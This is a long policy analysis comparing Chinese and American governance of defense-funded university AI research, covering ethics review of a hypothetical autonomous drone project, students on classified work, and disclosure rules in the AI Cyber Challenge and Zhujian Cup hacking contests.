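One of the three categories on the AI Measures' high-risk list is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health. Drones that choose and attack targets by themselves easily fit that description. But the rules do not define "highly autonomous", so the team could argue that its software only recommends targets, because an officer must press a button before each attack. It could also describe its work as basic research on algorithms rather than the development of a system.

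The university committee, not the drone team, makes the final decision on whether the project is on the list. If the committee approves the project at the first stage, the university must ask the government for an expert re-examination, which can still stop the project. Projects that the committee refuses do not go to re-examination.

The government panel includes specialists in the technology and experts in fields such as ethics and law. Members of the university's committee may not sit on it. Under the 2023 Measures, the panel checks whether the committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, taking into account the needs of technological development and China's actual situation. A supporter of the drones could use that wording to argue that China must not fall behind. The panel approves or disapproves, and the committee bases its final decision on the panel's opinion.

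After approval, the university has 30 days to register the project, including its plan and the results of both reviews. If the PLA later asked the team to remove the officer's button, the ethical risk would change, and the team leader would have to report that change. If the change was major, the project would have to go through both reviews again.

If several organizations work on the drones, they may accept one another's ethics reviews. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could let a company rely on approval from a university with a more lenient committee. The lead organization applies for the re-examination.

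Emergency reviews normally finish within 72 hours, including no more than 36 hours for the stage before re-examination. The procedure is meant for public emergencies such as disease outbreaks, and it is unclear whether an urgent military need would qualify. The 2023 rules forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### A ministry reviewing its own university

The drone team's re-examination would probably go to MIIT, which runs the university. Under the AI Measures, universities directly under central government bodies apply to the "relevant competent department", while other organizations apply to their province. For Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that department would presumably be the education ministry.

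MIIT, which helps write the high-risk list and is responsible for interpreting the AI Measures, would also be the university's supervisor in the drone case. It presumably wants its universities to succeed in defense research. An official who organized a strict panel could lose one of them a contract and upset the PLA.

The rules offer some protection. Experts rather than MIIT officials vote on the project, and they must declare any direct interest in it. MIIT can assign the work to one of the new ethics service centers, but a center is not allowed to carry out both reviews of the same project. However, MIIT would still choose the experts or the center, and nothing requires it to publish their names or their reasons. A panel organized by a ministry with no stake in defense contracts would be more convincing.

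### Could the project avoid the ordinary review?

If the PLA classified the drone contract, the need for ethics review would depend largely on a clause in the 2023 Measures. The clause requires people to handle matters involving national security or state secrets properly and "in accordance with laws and regulations". It refers to other law but does not exempt secret projects from ethics review. Other articles require committees to have rules for managing secrets and forbid members to disclose state secrets that they learn during a review, which suggests that the drafters expected committees to review some secret projects.

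Secrecy law could still make a proper review very difficult. The national rules on scientific secrets, *科学技术保密规定* (2015), define them as matters that only a limited group may know for a certain period. Guilin University of Technology's *桂林理工大学涉密科研项目保密管理办法* (2013) requires the leader of a classified project to strictly limit who may learn its secrets. An ethics committee needs members from outside the university and experts in ethics and law, and all of them would need permission to see the drone plans.

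Registration raises a similar problem, because security officers would be unlikely to let a team enter a classified weapons project into a civilian database. The national ethics registration platform's user manual (2023) covers both committees and listed projects, and a listed project's entry must include its plan. The university might set up a small committee of people with clearance, give the ordinary committee a vague summary or skip the review. The public rules do not specify which it should do.

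Another clause lets a government department's special ethics rules take priority in its own field if they follow the spirit of the general ones. The National Health Commission and three other bodies issued public rules for medicine, *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法*, in 2023. SASTIND, the government's defense science agency, could perhaps write similar rules for weapons. These could be stricter than the general rules, with a test for harm to civilians, or they could replace the outside experts with defense officials. There seem to be no public military rules on AI research ethics, but secret or internal ones may exist.

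The rules define "relevant competent departments" as State Council bodies. The Central Military Commission is not one, so on a plain reading it could not use the special-rules clause or organize the re-examination. The drone project is still subject to the rules because the university belongs to a civilian ministry, whoever its customer is. The ordinary path fits the PLA's own universities much less well, since they answer to the military. The commission could issue separate rules for its institutions and contracts on its own authority.

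The 2023 rules also let listed work skip re-examination if it already needs state approval and ethics is a condition of that approval. The AI Measures give civilian examples, such as the registration of generative AI services. A military approval process that included an ethics test might qualify, but no such process is publicly known.

Going by the text of the rules alone, an unclassified PLA contract at a civilian university seems to need the same review as any other AI project with comparable risks. Whether a classified contract needs that review is much less certain. The secrets clause does not say that classified projects are completely exempt, but a committee that cannot see a project can do little about it.

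### What the military signed

The Central Military Commission's science and technology committee was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 rules. This is fairly good evidence that the military helped shape the rules, or at least accepted them, and it makes a blanket military exemption harder to assume, but it does not prove that the PLA applies the rules to weapons. The cover notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), lists provincial and State Council departments and "relevant units" among its recipients, but does not name any military organization.

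The 2026 AI Measures cover research anywhere in China that may create the listed ethical risks, and do not limit this to civilian work. No military body signed them. According to SESEC's list, the signatories were six ministries and commissions, including MIIT, plus the central bank, the internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a national science association. The military's absence could mean that the drafters had civilian AI in mind, but two civilian academies that signed in 2023 were also missing, and that does not suggest their researchers are exempt.

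MIIT's science and technology department explained the new procedure step by step in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). The department gave algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of the dangers but did not mention the military, so a university administrator would find no guidance there on the drone contract.

Tsinghua University (2025) lists the documents that its staff must keep from the start of each defense project, including the feasibility study, budget, application, approval and contract. The list does not name an ethics decision. This is weak evidence that defense projects go without ethics review, because the list is open-ended and staff might file an ethics approval under another heading.

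### How university committees work in practice

Chinese scholars had serious doubts about ethics review before the AI Measures appeared. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), writing in the journal *Chinese Medical Ethics*, described committees that approved funding applications without a real review because the deadlines left no time for one. Some projects still did not get a real review after they were funded. Committees tended to put speed ahead of quality and the first review ahead of follow-up.

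The shortage of ethics committees is probably worse outside medicine. Zhou and colleagues found that universities had concentrated their committees in medical schools, while most AI institutes and companies had none. Most small or secrecy-bound research institutes also lacked one, even though their work could carry considerable ethical risk. Zhou and colleagues suggested that provinces set up regional committees to serve such institutes. This would give a classified project a committee to review it, but more people would then need access to classified information.

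They also doubted that re-examination would catch every dangerous project. Finding the listed projects among the others is hard, and they thought it unrealistic to rely on researchers and universities to report them. Researchers may avoid review on purpose or miss it by mistake, and panels without settled standards may reach different decisions on similar work. In the drone example, the leader could describe the software as "multi-agent task allocation" and attract no attention unless someone on the committee knew that the tasks were attacks.

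These are expert judgments, not measurements, and the 2024 article was written when the 2023 rules were new. Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026) later surveyed 313 organizations and found similar problems. There had been some progress, but rules were incomplete, ethics reviews were ineffective and monitoring of risks was weak. Companies were the furthest behind. The survey covers ethics governance in general, so it is only indirect evidence about military projects.

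Some universities have set up the required structure. The Suzhou institute's committee charter, *中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院科技伦理委员会章程* (2026), requires at least seven members, some of them outsiders, and a two-thirds vote. The committee must be independent of researchers and sponsors and can suspend or end a project. Administrators may not approve research without the committee's agreement. These rules would be an obstacle to the drone contract if the committee used its powers.

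The charter also shows how a university can influence its committee. The institute's Party and administrative leaders approve the list of candidates, which the wider university's ethics committee then vets. The same leaders can replace members they consider negligent or unsuitable, so a member who wanted to refuse a large PLA contract would be opposing people with power over their appointment. The committee's office is part of the research department, whose job includes supporting the institute's projects. American universities often house their review boards' staff in a research office too.

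Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) warn in a Fudan University report that tools for managing AI ethics throughout a system's life easily turn into checklists and "paper compliance". A drone team could submit a complete risk assessment, a log-keeping plan and a signed promise to behave ethically without anyone asking whether the drones should choose targets at all.

The government has been testing the new system. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes a pilot planned for 1 June to 30 November 2026. Each province would nominate one or two cities, which were to build committees and review centers, try out risk assessments and help turn successful methods into technical standards. Each province also had to carry out at least three expert re-examinations. MIIT planned to check progress monthly, and cities were to submit final reports. Regions that did well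 would receive public recognition and funding support.

Three re-examinations in six months is a low target for a province with a large AI industry, which suggests that officials had little experience with them. The reports could still be useful if they show how many projects the panels refused or changed, and why. But the provinces run these re-examinations, while universities that belong to central ministries apply directly to the ministries. The drone project would go through a ministry, so the pilot could succeed in every city without testing that route.

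## Students in defense-funded AI research

Graduate students write much of the code in university AI labs, and few people there are less able to turn down a project. The teenagers who joined a weapons course at Beijing Institute of Technology in 2018 knew what they were training for, but graduate students on classified Chinese projects may know much less, because some universities deliberately show them only parts of the work. An American student can usually read the call for proposals behind a Pentagon grant, but may depend on that grant for pay and tuition. Neither country seems to clearly protect a student who objects to a lawful project because of its purpose.

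### The 2018 weapons class

In 2018, Beijing Institute of Technology selected 27 boys and four girls, all 18 or under, from more than 5,000 candidates for a four-year "experimental programme for intelligent weapons systems", according to the journalist Stephen Chen in *China’s brightest children are being recruited to develop AI ‘killer bots’* (2018). A professor who helped choose them told Chen that the institute wanted creative thinking, a willingness to fight and persistence, and that students had to be patriots with "a passion for developing new weapons".

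The institute launched the program at the headquarters of Norinco, one of the world's largest arms makers, according to The Register's *Chinese teen braniacs are being trained to build new AI weapons* (2018). Each student would have two weapons scientists as mentors, a professor and someone from the defense industry. After a short program in the first semester, students would specialize in a field such as mechanical engineering, electronics or overall weapons design (*China recruits 31 ‘patriotic’ teens for training in AI weapons program*, 2018).

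An expert in international science policy told Chen that the course was "extremely powerful and troubling". Some of the alarm is about the students' age, though many countries, including the United States, let 18-year-olds join the armed forces or enter a military academy. The selection criteria matter more for safety, because a program that requires a passion for weapons is likely to turn away the people most inclined to question projects once they have learned enough to judge them.

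### What became of the class

The institute seems to have turned the class into an ordinary degree. Its 2019 application for a new major in intelligent unmanned systems describes an experimental class in the subject, which one of its schools had started in 2018. The institute's 2020 report on reforming its weapons courses describes a class in "intelligent electromechanical systems" that was meant to supply people for defense and military-civil fusion and, according to the report, helped win approval for the new major. Both were probably the weapons class under blander names, although neither document uses the name that appeared in the press.

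The electromechanical class seems to have admitted additional students after its first year. Three of its members appear in Beijing Institute of Technology's *2023年北京高校优秀本科毕业设计（论文）名单* (2023), a list of outstanding undergraduate theses. If they took the usual four years, they started in 2019. Their theses were on a blast-resistant structure for civil aircraft, a jumping robot modeled on a locust, and the movements of skiers. These subjects sound civilian, but a public prize list would presumably leave out secret work. A student outside the class is listed for a thesis on planning routes for drone swarms, so work with clearer military uses can also be public.

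The new major was still recruiting students in 2025. They study command decisions as well as design and control, and the course prepares them to design, build and test unmanned systems for land, sea, air and space (Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025级智能无人系统技术专业培养方案*, 2026). The plan's aims also include a sense of professional ethics.

In the 2019 application, the institute promised that graduates would recognize the legal and moral problems that unmanned systems may cause. The course list in the same application adds up to at least 154.5 credits but has no course on those problems. The closest is a compulsory general course on morality and law. Lecturers in other courses could discuss when a drone should fire, but nothing in the list requires them to.

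The institute gives much more attention to motivating students. Its 2022 application for a national teaching award describes surrounding them with the history and culture of the arms industry so that they will want to devote their careers to it. The student projects it lists include a lightweight weapon station for a drone and a vehicle that launches and recovers drone swarms. Students on projects like these almost certainly knew that their work had a military purpose.

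### Where the graduates go

There seems to be no public record of where the 31 students ended up. On an official form, the institute forecast that the new major would produce 30 graduates a year, with ten going to the state arms group, 18 to four other state defense groups, two to private companies and none to further study. The forecast for further study was probably far off, since 90% of the institute's 2022 graduates in weapons subjects went on to postgraduate study, according to the award application. The original class was due to graduate in 2022, so most of its members may have started their first jobs only recently, if at all.

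The share of the institute's weapons graduates who took defense jobs rose from 64% in 2010 to 85% in 2018. The institute offers this as proof that its teaching works, but the figures don't show whether the teaching changed students' minds or the courses attracted people who already wanted defense jobs.

The share is lower across whole universities. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2019 that roughly 30% of the Seven Sons' graduates who found jobs went into the defense sector. Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein found in a 2020 study for CSET that about three quarters of the graduates whom Chinese defense companies recruited in 2019 came from the Seven Sons. The companies rely heavily on these seven universities, but most of the universities' graduates may still work elsewhere.

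### Chinese students with access to state secrets

China's education and secrecy authorities set national rules for these students in *涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法* (2016). Before secret research or a classified thesis begins, the student must apply, the supervisor must confirm the application and the university must approve it. Only Chinese citizens without permanent or long-term residence abroad are eligible. Students sign a secrecy agreement and take at least four hours of secrecy training a year.

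Under the rules, a student can avoid secret work by not applying for it, but that choice may mean little if the supervisor has no other project to offer. The university must explain the secrecy duties beforehand, but the rules do not require anyone to explain the research's purpose and include no procedure for a student who wants to leave on moral grounds. The unmanned-systems laboratory's own rules have the same gaps.

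Some universities try to limit students' exposure to secret research. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences tells supervisors to break up a secret project before bringing in a student, so that the student sees as little of it as possible. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics issued trial rules in 2018 under which master's students should generally do no classified work. Project leaders must also divide up tasks to keep doctoral students away from anything above the lowest of China's three secrecy grades. The university's reason is that students move on and are hard to keep track of.

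Dividing the work spares students some burdensome duties but makes it harder for them to know what they are agreeing to. Suppose a laboratory has a secret contract for drones that attack radar stations. It could have one student work on recognizing objects in radar images, another on planning routes, and a third on sharing data over a weak radio link. Each could write a good thesis without learning what the three parts do together, and a student who asked might not be entitled to an answer.

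In China, controls on a classified thesis begin before the proposal and continue after the thesis is finished. Under Tsinghua University's 2021 rules, the student applies for a secrecy grade before presenting the proposal, the supervisor suggests a grade, and a designated official decides. Jilin University closes the proposal session to outsiders and arranges for people with security clearance to attend. The University of Science and Technology of China's 2007 rules require examiners to be cleared as well. National rules require students to write the secret parts on approved computers and forbid them to keep a copy of the finished thesis.

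Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics tightened its rules further in 2021. Only students sponsored by an employer may write a classified thesis, and only if they cannot remove the secret material (*涉密学位论文管理规定*, 2021). The thesis can stay secret for up to 10 years.

A thesis missing from the library is poor evidence of a military project, because unclassified theses can also be missing temporarily. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences lets students delay the release of work that involves a patent or a technical or commercial secret, normally for up to two years, with one more year possible.

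Secrecy also affects publishing, travel and jobs. Students need approval from their supervisor and university for each paper they publish. Under the national rules, universities are to assess students who cannot publish by separate standards and protect their chances of winning awards. These measures help students on campus, but not with employers who cannot read their work. The university keeps students' passports. To travel abroad, students need approval, a security briefing and a signed promise, and they must return the passport within a week of coming home. They also need their supervisor's permission to attend a conference inside China if foreigners are taking part.

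Nanjing's job restrictions could make it hard for a student to leave defense work. Graduates who have worked with secrets may in principle work only for government bodies, defense companies or firms that are mainly state-owned. To work elsewhere, a student must stop the secret work a year before graduating and then wait out a restricted period before leaving the university. A student who began to have doubts in the final year could not take a job at a private robotics company that summer. Some postgraduates may also take defense jobs they would not otherwise have chosen because of these rules. China revised its secrecy law in 2024, so universities may have changed some of these details.

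### Two students in the United States

A supervisor in an American engineering department might pay a doctoral student's stipend and tuition from an Army grant for research on recognizing vehicles in poor light. If the work counts as fundamental research, the student needs no clearance and may publish freely. The grant call is public, so the student can find out what the Army wanted. But the supervisor may describe the project only as computer vision, and a new student may not think to look up the call.

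If a student reads the funding call in the third year and wants to leave the project, a supervisor with other money can offer a different one. Otherwise the student must find a teaching post, a fellowship or a new supervisor, and may have to abandon half a thesis. A foreign student has more to lose, because a student visa normally requires full-time enrollment. Losing the grant does not end the visa, but a student who can no longer pay tuition may have to leave the university and then the country. This could happen even if the supervisor is sympathetic and nobody means to punish the student.

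A second student works part time at an affiliated center such as ARLIS at the University of Maryland. Classified projects there require a security clearance, which the US government grants only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. The student goes through a background investigation and signs a nondisclosure agreement that still applies after the job ends. Cleared people keep their passports but must report personal trips abroad in advance. On unclassified projects, the sponsor may still have to approve each paper, which could delay a thesis chapter.

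Maryland's regents prohibit theses that cannot be made public, so this student needs a separate body of open research to get a degree. The extra work gives the student some independence, because someone who leaves the center over a troubling project loses the pay but can keep the thesis. Iowa State's rule, which keeps most students off projects that restrict publication, offers similar protection. Both rules are mainly meant to let students publish and graduate, not to give them a say in what the technology is for.

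### Students who want the work

Many students are willing to do defense-funded research. Some want to serve their country, and others want steady pay or research problems they would not find in a civilian lab. The Pentagon's SMART scholarship pays tuition and a stipend, then gives the student a job at a defense facility. That can be a good deal for someone who could not otherwise afford graduate school. A security clearance also makes a graduate more attractive to defense employers. A student who worries about civilian deaths could decide that the best response is to join a team that tests targeting software for mistakes.

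Students may change their minds about defense work once they know more about it. SMART scholars owe the Defense Department a year of work for each year of funding and generally have to repay the money if they leave early. These terms are fair to someone who understood them at the start, but they make it expensive to leave over a later objection.

Surveys suggest that researchers distinguish between kinds of military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. In 2020 CSET surveyed AI professionals in American industry and found most of them positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Neither survey was designed to measure the views of students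 on military grants, who may be more willing than their classmates to do military work or more in need of money. But if students think similarly, a right to decline particular projects would suit more of them than a ban on military funding.

### When students object together

In spring 2024, students at MIT set up a protest camp to demand that the university stop accepting research money from Israel's Ministry of Defense. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, declined to end the projects and defended the faculty's academic freedom. Police cleared the camp on 10 May and arrested ten people. The campaign continued but did not win a ban on money from the ministry.

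The 1969 protesters objected to laboratories that MIT owned and could give up, whereas the 2024 protesters asked MIT's president to overrule individual professors. Many academics would resist that even if they disliked the sponsor. Academic freedom protects a professor's choice of project quite well, but it gives much less protection to the graduate student whom the professor pays to carry it out.

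### Which protections cover an objection to a project's purpose

| Protection | What it can do for a student | Does it cover an objection to a lawful project's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| US graduate union | Bargain over pay and conditions, and pursue grievances | Probably not, unless the contract includes such a right |
| US whistleblower law for defense contractors and grant holders | Forbid reprisals against employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing | Rarely |
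| Chinese laboratory's ethics complaint | Start an investigation, with the student's name kept confidential on request | Only if the student can point to a breach of the rules |
| China's national rules on students with secrets | Require advance notice of secrecy duties and fair assessment | No |

Graduate unions have become common at American universities since 2016, when the National Labor Relations Board ruled that student assistants at private universities count as employees. A union can help a student whose supervisor cuts their pay or adds hours after an argument. But employers generally do not have to bargain over which research they undertake. A union could ask for guaranteed funding while students change projects, which is easier to negotiate than a veto over sponsors because it concerns pay.

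The whistleblower law protects people who report a violation of law related to a defense contract or grant, gross waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A student who reported that a team had faked a drone's safety tests would have a good case if the student counted as an employee, but one who objected only to the drone's existence would have a very weak case. The law also protects only reports to certain recipients, such as an inspector general, members of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, so it does not cover talking to a newspaper.

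A student at the Chinese unmanned-systems laboratory could complain to its ethics committee that a project had skipped a required review, or that operators could not stop the drones, although they should be able to under the national AI rules. These complaints concern purpose and danger as well as procedure, so the written rules give the student more grounds for complaint than the American law does. But the complaint might go to the supervisor's colleagues. If the project was secret, telling a committee member who lacks clearance could be an offense.

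Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that students work on classified projects only if they opt in. This would be useful in both countries, and China's application procedure already resembles it in form. For the choice to be real, students would need to know the project's general purpose before agreeing and have an alternative if they declined. A department could, without the sponsor's permission, set aside enough money to pay a student for two semesters while they found another project.

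## Disclosure rules in two hacking contests: the AI Cyber Challenge and the Zhujian Cup

Software that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its computers or help an intruder break into them. Two contests with strong university ties had nearly opposite rules on disclosure. The AI Cyber Challenge, a Pentagon contest, required its finalists to publish the systems they had built. China's Zhujian Cup made students promise secrecy and may have had them attack a real network. The Zhujian Cup was not an AI contest, so only its rules on students and disclosure are relevant here.

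### A contest to find and repair flaws

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Teams built systems that searched open-source software for flaws and wrote patches to fix them. Hospitals, power companies and banks depend on this software, and volunteers maintain much of it.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organizers, reports that seven of the 42 teams that entered the AI Cyber Challenge reached the final in August 2025. Three of the seven had academic backgrounds. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, including KAIST, the target of the 2018 boycott.

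The seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs, and the systems together found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. Teams spent an average of about $152 per task attempted, whether or not the attempt produced a confirmed flaw.

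Scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge favored defense. A working patch earned three to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and won $4 million, on top of the $2 million that each finalist received after the semifinal. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4 points and won $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, won $1.5 million for third place. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability, because several rival systems stalled or crashed partway through.

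The patches also needed checking. About 16% of Team Atlanta's and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong, and two other finalists had much higher error rates. A bad patch can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying flaw, which leaves the owner believing the software is safe.

### The rule that finalists publish

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required finalists to release their semifinal and final systems under a recognized open-source license within two weeks of the final. This was a condition of competing in the final and of accepting the prize money, and DARPA could release a system itself if a team failed to. The requirement was in the rules before general registration closed, so universities could know when they entered that they could not keep a winning system private.

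The main reason was speed. Government Executive (2024) reported that the clause was meant to get the technology to software developers and security staff faster. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, gave a similar reason when four of the seven systems were released on the day of the results. DARPA also supported teams that wanted to commercialize their systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its winning entry.

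The rule exempted outside commercial products, including the large language models that the systems relied on. About 94% of what teams spent on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who downloads a finalist's system gets the code that organizes the work but has to supply a model. Model companies have some control because they can refuse to serve a suspected attacker. But users can switch to a newer model, so a system published in 2025 may become more capable without its makers changing it.

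The rules made no exception for a system that proved too dangerous to publish. They assigned nobody to make that judgment, although DARPA assigns ethics advisers to some of its programs. The closest safeguard was a requirement that teams build systems to find and fix flaws, and get written clearance from the organizers for any "other missions". This could not limit what other people did with the code after the contest.

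Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt the systems, or use the contest's data before patches reached the public. They answer that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can act first. This is a good argument for people who can install a patch quickly, but a weaker one for owners of old industrial equipment, who may take months. An attacker can also leave out the repair step. The researchers had an interest in publication too, since many of them had built the systems or run the contest.

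### What happened to the flaws and the tools

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18 of these, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the contest, worked with two open-source security groups to privately send each project's maintainers proof of the flaw and advice on repairing it. They keep the details secret until the maintainers release a fix or 90 days pass. The deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but users face some risk if there is still no fix when it expires.

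This protection had a gap. Four of the systems were already public when the private reporting had barely begun, so an outsider could in principle have run one on the same software and found the same flaws. DARPA could have closed the gap by waiting 90 days to release the systems, but that would also have delayed defenders' access to them.

DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trail of Bits has also worked with the US health department on flaws in medical devices.

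Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. A Theori researcher said the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some infrastructure companies thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Zhang and colleagues add that the published systems were built for large rented computing clusters, which a small volunteer project cannot easily afford. There is therefore good evidence that the finalists can improve other people's software, but much less that outsiders are using the published code, which was the point of releasing it. There also seems to be no public report of an attack that used one of the systems, though attackers would have little reason to disclose one.

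### The Zhujian Cup's secrecy pledge

Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, hosted the first Zhujian Cup on 30 and 31 December 2023. About 200 students from 29 universities took part. Cary and Benincasa (2024), in *Capture the (red) flag*, a study of Chinese hacking contests for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found the entry forms online. One was a political background check that asked about past punishments and problems in the student's family. Another was a pledge, in which students promised to:

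- attack only "authorized attack targets", without disrupting their service;
- help delete any data they took and any backdoors, or hidden ways back in, that they left behind;
- keep the tasks secret, both inside and outside their own institution;
- not disclose or exploit the flaws they found;
- accept legal responsibility if they leaked information and harmed the organizer or the country.

Cary and Benincasa suspect that the target was a real network, possibly one that Chinese intelligence wanted to enter. Hacking contests normally use a closed practice network, where there is no stolen data to delete. The university described part of the event as an attack on a "public network-target", and none of the sponsors was known for supplying practice networks. Participants in other contests usually write about how they solved the problems, but nobody seems to have done so here. The event also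 fell on New Year's weekend, when many foreign security teams are short-staffed. Cary and Benincasa also point to earlier cases, including a contest at another Chinese university whose timing matched attacks on an American defense company.

They say they have "no conclusive proof". The pledge is fairly strong evidence that students attacked something other than an ordinary practice network, but weak evidence about who owned the target. Companies and government agencies sometimes invite testers to attack their own working networks, and would want the same promises about data, backdoors and service. "Authorized" could mean that the owner had agreed or only that the organizer had. The date also has an innocent explanation, since students are free at weekends. Neither the university nor the Chinese government seems to have replied publicly to the suspicion. Evidence of the owner's consent would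 largely resolve it.

Even if the target was innocent, the pledge made independent review difficult. A student who wondered whether the attack was legal could not describe it to a professor or an ethics committee at home without breaking the promise. The other 28 universities therefore had little chance of hearing about the attack from their students. None of the clauses that Cary and Benincasa translated required the organizers to tell students who owned the target.

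China has also held contests closer to DARPA's, in which automated systems look for flaws. CSET counted at least seven between 2017 and 2021. A military university won the first, and by 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department was running one. CSET concluded that this put the military in an ideal position to pick out the best tools and people. There seems to be no public evidence that China required winners to publish their systems.

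### Who hears about a flaw first

The two governments also have different rules for flaws found outside contests. In July 2021, three Chinese agencies issued rules that took effect that September. They require a software maker to report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry (MIIT) within two days of learning of it, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

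Repairs often take longer than two days, so MIIT can learn about a flaw while everyone who uses the software is still exposed. It could use that time to warn power companies and hospitals. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) argue in *Sleight of hand* that China turns the flaws it collects into weapons. The ministry also runs Northwestern Polytechnical University, though that does not show that the university sees the reports.

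The two-day reporting duty applies to companies, not students. On a strict reading, a contestant should tell only the software's maker about a flaw until a patch is public, but Cary and Benincasa say that some Chinese researchers also report to the ministry out of fear. A 2018 notice had already required contests to pass flaws to the police and "other relevant departments". It also confirmed that hackers must ask the police before traveling to contests abroad.

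The US government also keeps some software flaws for its own use. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to disclose a flaw the government knows about or keep it for use against adversaries. The National Security Council oversees the process, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Keeping a flaw carries risks for everyone who uses the software. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools allegedly stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), as Insurance Journal (2025) recounts.

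Gold Eagle, a newer American program, comes closer to the Chinese system. It is a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, and an executive order in June 2026 led to it. Its members include the defense secretary and the director of the NSA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. CPO Magazine reported that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute is helping to build its reporting platform.

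| | China's 2021 rules | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those in a company's own products | Those the US government knows about | Those that AI finds and participants share |
| Is reporting compulsory for companies? | Yes, within two days | No | No |
| Main government role | MIIT receives the reports | Officials choose between disclosure and secrecy | Agencies coordinate checking and repair |

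The most important difference is that an American company can refuse to share a flaw with its government, while a Chinese company lawfully cannot. The United States has also published the charter it uses to decide whether to keep a flaw secret, and China seems to have no public equivalent. But the charter does not show how often officials keep flaws secret, and Gold Eagle could give the NSA early knowledge of flaws it might want to exploit. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on flaw disclosure, criticized the June order for not explaining how flaws will reach defenders. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that the government had oversold the program, but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

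OpenAI's plan for handling the flaws its AI finds gives priority to the people who can fix them. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan's five stages let a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Should universities release tools like these?

The measurable benefits of openness to defenders include the 83 flaws found after the contest. Openness also lets outsiders check the claims. Zhang and colleagues used the code and the contest's records to show that many patches were wrong. A hospital considering one of the systems needs to know that, and a company selling a secret product might not have disclosed it.

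Anthropic chose the opposite approach in spring 2026. It judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release and gave access only to large technology companies and about 40 other organizations. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws, more than 99% of them unpatched at the time of disclosure, according to a May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). With so many flaws unpatched, a head start was very valuable to defenders, but only the organizations Anthropic selected got one. A volunteer maintainer outside the group had to wait for someone inside it to help.

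Withholding one tool also protects less as other tools catch up. In November 2026 a reporter with no coding experience described using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use, which took six hours (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). Keeping Team Atlanta's code secret would not have stopped that. But the same abilities make mistakes more harmful. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's findings that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and that attacks on known flaws are rising.

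The spread of AI tools also weakens the case for governments keeping flaws secret. If a free model can find a flaw, a rival government or a criminal can probably find it too, and an agency that keeps it secret leaves its own country exposed. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the growing number of flaws found by AI calls for changes to the American process.

On this evidence, DARPA was probably right to publish. The systems were built for repair, their makers have used them to fix important software, and similar abilities were spreading anyway. Those reasons would not justify publishing a university tool that only breaks into networks, or the details of a flaw that nobody has had time to fix. But DARPA promised in 2023 to publish, almost two years before anyone could test the final systems, and nobody can recall code once it is public. A future contest could keep the promise to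 publish but let an independent panel delay a release for up to 90 days if tests show the system is much better at attack than at repair.

The secrecy at the Zhujian Cup is harder to defend as a safety measure. Keeping a flaw secret for a short time protects users while the maker prepares a patch, but the translated pledge sets no end date and doesn't require anyone to tell the maker. The organizers could fix both problems without revealing how the students got in by reporting each flaw to the maker and letting students discuss it once a patch is out.

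## The 2026 Pentagon audit of thirty universities' foreign ties

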